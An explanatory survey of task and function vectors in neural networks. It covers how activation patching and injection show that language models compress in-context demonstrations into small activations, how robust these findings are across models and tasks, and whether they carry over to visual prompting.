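# Task vectors in neural networks and whether they carry over to visual tasks

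## What is a task vector?

A task vector is an activation, or a small set of activations, that encodes which task a neural network is to perform. Researchers obtain one by running the network on a few examples of a task and recording part of its internal state. They then insert the recorded activations into a new run that contains no examples. If the network performs the task on a new input, the activations encoded the task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported such vectors in language models. *Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported them in a model that handles only images. The findings appear similar, but the two kinds of model take in prompts differently and produce different outputs, so a result about one may not hold for the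 other.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

All of these models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, the units that the input is first split into. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, "Colosseum" is four tokens for the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). In images, a token is usually a square patch. The models in *Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, which makes 196 tokens.

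The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer. Bar and colleagues' models have 24 layers, and each hidden state has 1,024 numbers. "Activation" is a broader term for any intermediate result in the network.

Each layer changes a hidden state by adding to it. Todd and colleagues write the state of the last token after layer ℓ as

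h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a(ℓ,1) + … + a(ℓ,J)

Here m(ℓ) is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a block that processes each token separately, and a(ℓ,1) to a(ℓ,J) are the outputs of the layer's J attention heads. An attention head moves information between tokens by assigning a weight to each position it can access and adding a weighted mix of the information at those positions. All the information about earlier words in the last token's state got there through attention heads.

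In a language model, an attention head can use information only from its own position and earlier ones, so only the last token has access to the whole prompt. The model computes its next word from that token's final state, which makes the last token a natural place to look for a task vector. The image model that Hojel and colleagues studied does not process its patches in sequence, so it has no obvious equivalent of a last token.

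### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the input, with no change to the network's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. A text prompt might read:

France → Paris, Kenya → Nairobi, Japan →

Each completed pair is a demonstration and the final, unanswered input is the query. The prompt doesn't name the task, yet a language model will usually continue with "Tokyo". Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested country-to-capital on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with 494 million parameters. It answered 1.9% of the test items correctly with no demonstrations and 97.0% with 16. Without demonstrations, the model mostly repeated its input. The capitals must have been in the weights already, since 16 pairs cannot reveal the capital of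 a country outside the list. The demonstrations added the information that capitals were wanted.

The image version, visual prompting, uses a single picture divided into a two-by-two grid. Bar and colleagues placed a photograph in the top row beside its segmentation mask, a two-colour image that marks which pixels belong to the main object. The bottom row held a new photograph and an empty cell. They asked the model to fill the empty cell as it would repair a damaged picture. If the model had picked up the pattern, it would produce a mask for the new photograph.

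It works far less well than the text example. Bar and colleagues' best model scored between 24 and 30 on the four parts of a standard segmentation dataset, where 100 means that the predicted and true masks overlap exactly. Copying the mask from the demonstration scored between 13 and 18. The training data mattered a great deal. The same architecture scored between 2 and 7 when they trained it on ordinary photographs alone, without the 88,645 figures they had collected from computer-vision papers. Many of those figures already had a grid layout.

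### The claim

The task-vector hypothesis splits in-context learning into two stages. Let S stand for the demonstrations and x for the query. A function G turns the demonstrations into a vector z, and a function F computes the answer y from the query and that vector:

z = G(S)

y = F(x, z)

Hendel and colleagues proposed this split for text, in slightly different notation, and Hojel and colleagues applied it to images. The query is not an input to G, and the demonstrations affect F only through z.

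A transformer need not work like this, because its attention heads can draw on the demonstrations and the query together at every layer. It could, for instance, use a nearest-neighbour method, finding the demonstration closest to the query and adapting its answer. Such a network would never represent the task separately from the query. The split is also informative only because z is small. If z could be any size, it could be a copy of the demonstrations. In practice, z is a single hidden state or the outputs of some of the attention heads, whereas a prompt with 16 demonstrations produces dozens of hidden states at every layer.

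Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a trained model behaves this way. Hendel and colleagues ran a language model on a set of demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the final arrow's hidden state after some layer L. They then ran the model on the real query and an arrow, with no demonstrations, and replaced the arrow's state after layer L with the recorded one. Using a dummy query meant that G did not receive the real query, and removing the demonstrations meant that F did not receive them. They chose L by testing the possible layers on separate data.

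Several results would count against the claim. The run with the replaced state might do no better than a run without demonstrations, whichever layer the state came from. The vector might work only when the dummy query resembles the real one, which would mean that G depends on the query. Or the method might work on some tasks and fail on others. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted that a single vector would fail on high-rank mappings (roughly, rules that do not reduce to a few independent directions of change) and confirmed this in practical language models. Their result limits the claim to certain kinds of task but does not refute it for the rest.

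Accuracy is also a rather forgiving test, since two procedures can agree on the top answer and differ in everything else. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, start from a probabilistic version of the split:

P(y | x, S) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | S) dv

On this view, the demonstrations make some candidate tasks v more probable than others, and the model's prediction averages over the candidates. A task vector replaces that average with a single value. Kwon and colleagues therefore compared the model's full next-token probabilities when given demonstrations with those when given the vector. They measured the gap by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. On four text-classification datasets and two models, a smaller gap went with higher accuracy, and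 most correlations were stronger than 0.6. A vector could still achieve good accuracy but do poorly on this stricter measure.

### A worked example

The model and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, called offset, switch and region. An experimenter runs the model on six prompts and records the last token's hidden state after a middle layer. Three prompts demonstrate country-to-capital and three demonstrate country-to-language. By mistake, the capital prompts use only European countries and the language prompts use only African ones.

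| Task in the prompt | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | (10, 4, 7) | (11, 5, 5) | (9, 3, 6) | (10, 4, 6) |
| Country to language | (10, −4, −5) | (9, −5, −6) | (11, −3, −7) | (10, −4, −6) |

Averaging removes what varies between prompts for the same task, such as the particular countries, but keeps everything they share, including anything the experimenter overlooked.

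Suppose also that the later layers output the capital if switch is above 2, the language if it is below −2, and the query itself if it is in between. They do not use region, and they output nonsense if offset is outside the range from 5 to 15. With no demonstrations, the prompt "Japan →" gives the state (9, 1, 0), so the model outputs "Japan".

| What the experimenter does to (9, 1, 0) | New state | Output |
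|---|---|---|
| Patches in the capital average | (10, 4, 6) | Tokyo |
| Patches in the language average | (10, −4, −6) | Japanese |
| Injects the capital average | (19, 5, 6) | nonsense |
| Injects the capital average minus the overall average | (9, 5, 6) | Tokyo |
| Patches region only, from the capital average | (9, 1, 6) | Japan |
| Patches switch only, from the capital average | (9, 4, 0) | Tokyo |

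Patching means replacing an activation with one from another run, or with an average over runs. The model can still answer about Japan because "Japan" is a separate token whose hidden states the experimenter did not change, and attention heads in later layers can get the word from there.

Injection means adding a vector to the activation that is already there. In the example, adding the raw average counts the offset twice, because every run already contains it. Subtracting the average over all six runs, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 4, 6), which can be added without doubling the offset. Real models have the same problem. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) added average activations to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the raw averages and 45.7% after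 subtracting the general mean, though subtracting it did not help at every layer.

Hendel et al. and Hojel et al. use patching, while Todd et al. use injection. A weak result may therefore reflect how the vector was inserted rather than an absence of task information.

The last two rows of the table show that an activation can correlate with the task without affecting the output. Region distinguishes the two tasks even better than switch does, but patching region changes nothing. Hojel and colleagues rank activations by how well they distinguish tasks, using a score that divides the variance across all runs by the average variance within a task. In the example, the score is 1 for offset, 25 for switch and 55 for region, so the highest score goes to an activation that has no effect. The same can happen with images. A segmentation mask has two colours and a restored photograph has many, so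 an activation that only tracks colour will differ reliably between the two tasks. Hojel and colleagues warn of this, and they used the score mainly to build intuition. For the search itself, they patched activations and measured the output.

Lincroft and colleagues describe the difference as between observing a state, which shows what a model represents, and intervening on it, which shows what the model uses. Even an intervention needs controls. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two when patching attention heads. One takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect cannot come from the particular words. The other patches the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the group under study. In the invented example, prompts about the capitals of Asian countries would have exposed the oversight.

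According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, restoring a behaviour by patching shows that the activation is sufficient for it. To test whether the activation is necessary, an experimenter has to patch a state from an uninformative run into a run that works. Most task-vector experiments test sufficiency, so they show that a model can perform the task from the vector but leave open how much it relies on the vector when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt tested.

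### Task vectors made of weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had already used the name "task vector" for a different object, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they borrowed it. A weight-space task vector is the difference between two sets of weights, τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained), where fine-tuning is further training on one task. Adding it to a model with a scaling factor λ gives new weights θ + λτ, and with λ = 1 the original model becomes the fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on language models and on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. When they added two vectors, drawn from eight image-classification tasks, to one model, it kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separately fine-tuned models. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic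 in the Tangent Space*, trace the success of this addition to "weight disentanglement", a property of the weights, and Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, note that it normally requires vectors from the same architecture and the same starting weights. Other work links weight-space and activation task vectors. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a context on a transformer block equals the effect of a small change to its weights, but their change depends on the query token, while τ is the same for every input. Skianis and Likas had large language models edit a smaller model's weights, and in 89 of 138 annotated runs the main strategy was to write an activation task vector into them. Still, τ comes from many steps of training on a dataset and exists before any prompt is given, whereas the activation vector z has to form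 within a single run, from a handful of demonstrations. An image classifier can support arithmetic on its weights without compressing demonstrations into an activation, so the CLIP results leave open whether activation task vectors carry over to visual tasks.

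## What did the first experiments in language models show?

Two groups working independently posted preprints on the same day in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues asked how much of in-context learning passes through a single hidden state. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry the task information to that state.

### Patching a whole hidden state

Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query so that the hidden state at the final arrow token would not contain information about the real query. They also tried blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly.

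The first experiments used seven open models: LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion, and GPT-J. The 18 tasks covered operations on letters and lists, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, and every answer was a single token. On the development data used to choose the layer L, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in every model, although GPT-J has 28 layers and the largest LLaMA has 60. This fits the two-stage account, because at an early layer the arrow's state does not yet encode the task, and at a late one too few layers remain to apply it to the query.

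For each task, Hendel and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with demonstrations, the patched run, and a baseline with neither demonstrations nor a vector. Averaged over tasks, patching kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while the baseline reached only 10–20%. Some of their results for LLaMA 13B show how much the tasks differ:

| Task | Baseline | Vector patched in | Ordinary prompting |
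|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

On the country-to-capital task, the model performs nearly as well with the vector as with demonstrations. The task of giving the first item of a list is weak evidence, since the model usually does this even without the vector. Vectors also clearly fail on some tasks, which the averages don't show. In Pythia 2.8B, the Spanish-to-English vector scored 0.76, close to the 0.82 of ordinary prompting, but the English-to-Spanish vector scored 0.26, compared with 0.76 for ordinary prompting.

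If the two-stage account is right, the vector should also stay much the same when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying both. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks, and they formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot. The dummy query therefore had little influence on the vector.

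### When the vector and the demonstrations conflict

Those runs did not show whether the model relies on the vector when the prompt also contains demonstrations. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and patched in the vector for another. The two tasks always took the same kind of input but required different outputs. For instance, the prompt might show letters followed by the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from prompts that showed letters followed by their capitals.

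| Task A, in the demonstrations | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A, ordinary run | Accuracy on B, conflicting run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, even though the demonstrations of A were still in the prompt and the attention heads in later layers could still attend to them. The query's hidden states had also been computed with those demonstrations in context, and the patch did not change those states. At most 23% of the answers in the first pair, and 5% in the third, could have been answers to A. Hendel and colleagues concluded that once the vector is in place, the model relies mainly on it and largely disregards the demonstrations.

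The second pair is weaker evidence than the other two. If the patch had only erased task A, the model might have fallen back on its default behavior, which for lists is often to give the first item. Baseline accuracy on that task ranged from 0.30 to 0.96 across the seven models, so the second pair could look like a success even if the vector held no information about B. That explanation fails for the other two pairs, because baseline accuracy for uppercase letters and "-ing" forms was zero in every model.

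The test goes further than patching into a prompt without demonstrations, because it shows that changing one hidden state can override a task the model would otherwise have performed. This supports the claim that the later layers depend on that state for the task. However, the test shows which source the model follows when the hidden state and the demonstrations indicate different tasks. In an ordinary run they indicate the same task, and the demonstrations may still add something, such as the details of a less familiar rule. The shortfall on B in the first two pairs may reflect this. Hendel and colleagues suggested that it came partly from the usual loss of accuracy under patching and perhaps partly from the demonstrations of A.

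### Finding the heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues started from a similar observation. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and injected the average at layer 12 of GPT-J as it processed a prompt without demonstrations. The model then produced the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained the task, but also everything else the prompts had in common. To isolate the task information, they examined each attention head separately, because only attention heads can move information from the demonstrations to the last token.

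Their method was causal mediation analysis, which scores a component by how much of the correct behaviour returns when an experimenter restores that component alone. It needs a prompt in which the behaviour has broken down. Todd and colleagues made such prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations. An antonym prompt might then read:

hot → short, tall → slow, fast → cold, big →

The format and the kind of words are unchanged, but the pairs no longer follow a rule. A head that carries only the format should therefore score close to zero.

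For each task t, they first ran the model on 100 intact prompts with ten demonstrations each and averaged each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā(t) for a given head a. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt p̃ twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by ā(t). The causal indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y:

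CIE(a | p̃) = P(y | p̃, a := ā(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after the prompt above, and 0.15 with one head restored, that head's effect is 0.05. The average indirect effect is the mean over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over all tasks:

AIE(a) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (1/|P̃ₜ|) Σ CIE(a | p̃)

Here T is the set of tasks and P̃ₜ is the set of shuffled prompts for task t. The GPT-J experiments used 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each.

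A few heads stood out, mostly in the early-middle layers. Todd and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads, because accuracy on most tasks stopped rising much after ten. They kept more in the other models, up to 100 in Llama 2 70B. At the last token, GPT-J's ten heads attended mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. Three of them were also induction heads, which help a model copy repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and attending to whatever followed it. The heads that help with copying and those that carry task information therefore partly overlap.

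No single head had a large effect. The best in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by about 0.053 on average. Todd and colleagues therefore added the heads' average outputs together, and they called the sum a function vector:

v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the selected heads

The selected heads are the same for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The heads are in different layers, but each adds its output to the same running total, the hidden state, so their average outputs can be summed and injected at a single layer. When Todd and colleagues instead added each head's average output at its own layer, the results were about as good.

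*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) later reused the score on 37 of the same tasks and named the high-scoring heads "FV heads". Choosing the heads with the largest outputs is simpler but can fail completely. When *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested this rule, the resulting vector scored 0.00 on capitals at every strength, because some heads have large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task.

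### Using function vectors in new prompts

Todd and colleagues injected the function vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. They did this for prompts with shuffled demonstrations and for queries with no demonstrations. The accuracies below are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capitals, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals.

| Model and vector | Shuffled demonstrations | No demonstrations |
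|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), no vector | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures include only test items that the model answered correctly when given ten intact demonstrations. They measure how much of the model's existing ability the vector recovers, so they are higher than plain accuracy would be on a task the model finds hard. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues repeated the test without this filter and found only slight drops on a few tasks.

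The function vector worked much better with shuffled demonstrations than with none. Shuffled demonstrations still show the answer format and the kind of word required, and GPT-J reached 39.1% accuracy with them even without the vector. The vector supplies the missing rule but apparently not everything else in a prompt.

Results also varied widely between tasks. In one set of tests without demonstrations, the vector for capitals scored 83.2% and the one for past tense 19.7%. On 34 further tasks, the average score without demonstrations was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vectors for synonyms, sentiment and an athlete's sport had little effect.

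To find out whether the vector depended on the question-and-answer format of the original prompts, Todd and colleagues tried 20 other formats on GPT-J. Average accuracy without demonstrations rose from 6.2% to 40.0%, with a large spread between formats. They then injected vectors into ordinary sentences that had no demonstrations and no question-and-answer structure:

| Start of the sentence | Vector | GPT-J alone | With the vector |
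|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | Antonym | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | Antonym | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | Antonym | 2.4% | 52.7% |
| The word "x", means | English to French | 0.0% | 51.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | English to French | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| If you ever travel to x, you have to visit | Country to capital | 23.2% | 70.4% |

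The third row resembles Hendel and colleagues' conflict test, except that the vector now conflicts with an explicit phrase. The sentence calls for a synonym, but with the vector GPT-J gave an antonym about half the time, such as "heal" for "injure".

These tests were scored more leniently than the earlier ones. An answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, or the first ten for capitals. Todd and colleagues also injected the vector again at every new token. With the English-to-French vector, GPT-J sometimes gave the translated word and then carried on in French, and they took this as a sign that the vector captured more than single-word translation. Repeated injection could also have pushed each new word towards French, so this observation is weaker evidence than the accuracy figures.

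Todd and colleagues also added and subtracted function vectors to make vectors for new tasks, with mixed success.

### How the two methods differ

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both insertions as one formula. If h is the hidden state and v the vector, the new state is

h ← αh + λv

For Hendel and colleagues' patching, α is 0 and λ is 1. For Todd and colleagues' injection, both are 1.

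| | Hendel and colleagues | Todd and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they record | the arrow's whole hidden state | outputs of selected attention heads |
| Source | one prompt with a dummy query | average over 100 prompts |
| Layer for insertion | chosen on development data | about a third of the depth |
| Insertion | replaces the state | adds to the state |

A whole hidden state is easy to obtain because it takes a single run and no search for heads. But it also includes anything else in the state at the arrow, such as traces of the particular demonstrations. Averaging over 100 prompts removes most of those traces, and selecting heads excludes much of what all prompts share. Searching for heads also gives some idea of how the task information reaches the last token, which Hendel and colleagues' method does not show.

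The two studies' accuracies are not directly comparable because their data, scoring and filtering differ. Todd and colleagues obtained 9.5% by adding average hidden states to the existing state, and Jorgensen and colleagues found in the same model that raw averages work poorly when added. The 9.5% therefore does not show that whole states hold little task information. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state instead and reached 72% on capitals in GPT-J, where ordinary prompting reached 80%.

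The two methods probably recover much the same information. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) tested both and found that each worked across a range of tasks. Effective vectors of both kinds came mainly from the colon just before the answer. However, the paper could not get function vectors to work in Gemma 3, a newer model family, and Da Silva and colleagues found both methods unreliable across 36 models.

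### What the vectors decode to

A hidden state, such as a task vector, has the same size as the vector from which the model computes its next token. Researchers can therefore apply the model's final output step to a task vector and see which tokens score highest, a technique known as the logit lens.

In LLaMA 13B, the top 20 tokens decoded from Hendel and colleagues' vector for French to English included "English" and "translate". The top tokens for the capitals vector included "capital" and "cities", as well as "Paris" and "Madrid". The words describing the tasks had not appeared in the prompts. But the lists also contained many unrelated tokens, such as "Mason" and "immer", and the results were less readable in other models. In Pythia 12B, the vector for French to English decoded to single letters and common words such as "in" and "and", but it still scored 0.68, compared with 0.80 for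 ordinary prompting.

Most of Todd and colleagues' vectors decoded to possible answers for their tasks. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the vector for past tense gave "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "negate" and "counterpart", and the English-to-French vector gave meaningless fragments.

These lists suggest that function vectors might work simply by making certain words more likely. The vector for capitals, for example, might raise the probability of the names of capitals, and the rest of the model would select the right one. To test this, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decoded to almost exactly the same probabilities as the originals. One version matched the probabilities of the 100 most probable tokens, and the other matched those of all 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. They then tried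 each new vector as a function vector in prompts without demonstrations.

| Task | Original vector | Matches top 100 tokens | Matches whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

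Matching the top 100 tokens left four of the six tasks below 6%, so the favoured words alone do not explain the effect. Capitals are a partial exception, perhaps because a list of capitals largely defines that task. The results in the last column, from matching the whole vocabulary, are harder to interpret. This recovered most of the effect for antonyms and French, but the new vector may have worked because it was close to a copy of the original. A hidden state in GPT-J has only 4,096 numbers, and matching 50,000 probabilities constrains them tightly.

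Todd and colleagues had other evidence against the simple explanation that the vector acts directly on the output words. When they injected the vector for capitals into a prompt about South Africa, the largest increases were for the first tokens of "Pretoria" and "Johannesburg". "London" and "Moscow", which the vector decodes to, rose much less. If the vector acted directly on the output words, it should also work as well near the end of the network as in the middle, but its effect fell sharply when it was injected beyond about two-thirds of the way through. The later layers evidently have to process the vector together with the query.

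The vector also cannot be a fixed step from one word's representation to another's, because antonyms work in both directions. If adding v to "big" gave "small", then adding v to "small" would have to give "big", which is possible only if v is zero. The same holds for any task whose answers form a cycle. Yet the vector for "next item" worked on such cycles, leading GPT-J to answer "Monday" for "Sunday" and "a" for "z".

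Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this again on 12 tasks and six models of seven to nine billion parameters. Each vector was the average hidden state in prompts with demonstrations minus the average in prompts without them, rather than a sum of attention head outputs. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to incoherent tokens. So although readable words can hint at which task a vector encodes, a vector that doesn't decode to them may still encode a task.

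## How well have the language results held up?

The first experiments covered few models, and in most of their tasks a single demonstration can be enough to infer the rule. Researchers have since tested more models, rules that take several demonstrations to infer, and tasks stated as instructions. Task vectors appear in many of these settings, but they are less reliable than they appeared from the early averages. For some rules, information about the task seems to be spread over several tokens.

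### Reliability across models

Da Silva and colleagues tested both methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and French, Spanish, German and Italian. For each combination of model and task, they inserted the vector into prompts without demonstrations and divided the resulting accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five demonstrations. They tried every layer, and for function vectors they also varied the number of heads (2 to 1,024) and a multiplier on the vector's strength (0.5 to 64). The table gives the share of combinations that passed each fraction of five-demonstration accuracy.

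| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Whole hidden state | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, function vectors passed the 90% mark in only a fifth of cases. Searching for better settings raised this to about half, so poor settings could explain much of the shortfall. But the search figures are generous, because for a model with 32 layers each is the best result from up to 2,048 settings, and the same 50 test words were used to choose the best setting and to score it. Even with the search, about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of ordinary accuracy.

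Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in which models responded to function vectors, except that translation out of English often failed. Patching whole hidden states was more consistent in large models and worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, improved the average results for function vectors but worsened them for whole states. None of the design choices they compared, including depth, vocabulary and attention type, explained the differences between models.

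Models differed most strikingly in how many heads the function vector needed. On the capitals task, GPT-J came close to its best result with only 2 of its 448 heads. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for the same task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. This undermines the claim that only a few heads encode the task. It is weaker evidence against the claim that one vector can represent the task, because the sum of 512 head outputs is still a single vector the size of a hidden state.

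Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt got better results in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* In most of their 12 models, all with seven billion parameters or fewer, adding the function vector restored most of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. But they added it to prompts with shuffled demonstrations, where Todd and colleagues' vectors had also worked much better than in prompts with no demonstrations, so the result is compatible with Da Silva and colleagues' findings. The exception was Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that its attention heads may be too narrow, with outputs of 80 numbers where similar models have 128.

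### Rules that need several demonstrations

One demonstration of country-to-capital raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 0 to 70% in experiments by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models*. They call this a knowledge task, because the demonstration only has to point to something the model already knows. They compared it with a categorisation task in which the model labels random strings of letters. Strings of up to five characters get a 0 and longer ones get a 1, so a prompt might read:

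wkc → 0, fezffgghijk → 1, niaps →

No single example can show where the boundary lies. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80% accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues patched in the hidden state from the last position of a prompt with demonstrations. For capitals, a state from a prompt with at least three demonstrations worked as well as the demonstrations themselves. For string length, accuracy stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

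To find where the missing information was, Zheng and colleagues computed a saliency score for each pair of tokens. The score multiplies the attention between the two tokens by how strongly the model's error depends on that attention. In the middle layers, the highest scores were between the answers in the demonstrations (the 0s and 1s) and the final arrow. They therefore proposed that the hidden state of each answer token stores what its demonstration reveals about the rule, and they called these hidden states rule vectors.

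Researchers tested the idea with two runs, one using eight intact demonstrations and the other using eight demonstrations with different strings and random answers, which gave no usable rule. At a given layer, they replaced the hidden state of every answer token in the second run with its counterpart from the first. In the middle layers, this brought accuracy close to that of the intact prompt. They repeated the comparison on simpler and harder strings, on single digits (is the digit at least 5?) and on pairs of numbers (is y at least x?).

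| Task | Intact prompt | Last-position state, one prompt | Last-position state, averaged | Rule vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Strings of any letters | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Digits | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Number pairs, 8 demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Number pairs, 16 demonstrations | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

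Rule vectors usually did better, but the differences are modest. Zheng and colleagues write that rule vectors scored higher on every task, although the averaged state was slightly ahead on digits. The comparison is also uneven because it sets 8 or 16 hidden states against one. Averaging alone improved the single vector on all five tasks, and better extraction might improve it further. Dong and colleagues note that other researchers have strengthened task vectors by combining hidden states from several layers and several arrow tokens. The results therefore show that the usual vector fails on these rules, but they don't rule out a single vector that works.

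Patching the answer tokens also helped on capitals, and it worked best at earlier layers than patching the last position. For a knowledge task, the information apparently gathers at the answer tokens and converges on the final arrow in later layers. Zheng and colleagues did not see this convergence for string length. On that task, the model may keep a separate record of each demonstration and combine the records only when it processes the query, somewhat like the nearest-neighbour method that the task-vector hypothesis was meant to exclude.

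A simple nearest-neighbour method would have to compare string lengths, but when Zheng and colleagues erased the length information from the rule vectors, accuracy dropped sharply only in early layers. It hardly dropped around layer 13, where patching worked. By that layer, the answer tokens seem to hold something more abstract than a length paired with a label. These results come from one small model, and other language models may behave differently.

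### Detecting a task and executing it

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found a similar division between answers and arrows when they broke task vectors down with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

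Task vectors don't decompose well this way, because they average over many prompts and the autoencoder learned from individual hidden states. The first attempts on Gemma-1 2B, a model with two billion parameters, gave many irrelevant features. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore added a step they call task vector cleaning. They started with the autoencoder's weights θ for the features, injected the vector that these weights describe into prompts without demonstrations, and adjusted θ to minimise

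L(θ) = L_NLL(θ) + λ‖θ‖₁

The first term is low when the model gives the correct answers a high probability. The second is the total size of the weights, and minimizing it pushes the weights of unneeded features towards zero. Across several models, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features and kept the vector's effect.

Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these activate just before a task is completed, as when the antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their activation fell on the arrows. Task-detection features activate once a task has been completed, and about 97% of their activation fell on the answers. Disabling the detection features made the matching execution features much weaker on most tasks. The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming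 a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues saw on the capitals task, where the answer tokens mattered before the final arrow did. It also shows that a task vector can have parts. Tasks that translate from English share a general translation feature, and the vector needs a second feature to specify the target language.

Some features are also less specific than the names of their tasks. An earlier post on the same project, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, describes a detection feature for the country-to-capital task that activates on capitals even in texts that never mention the country. The vector may therefore encode something like "a capital comes next", with the query and the later layers determining which capital.

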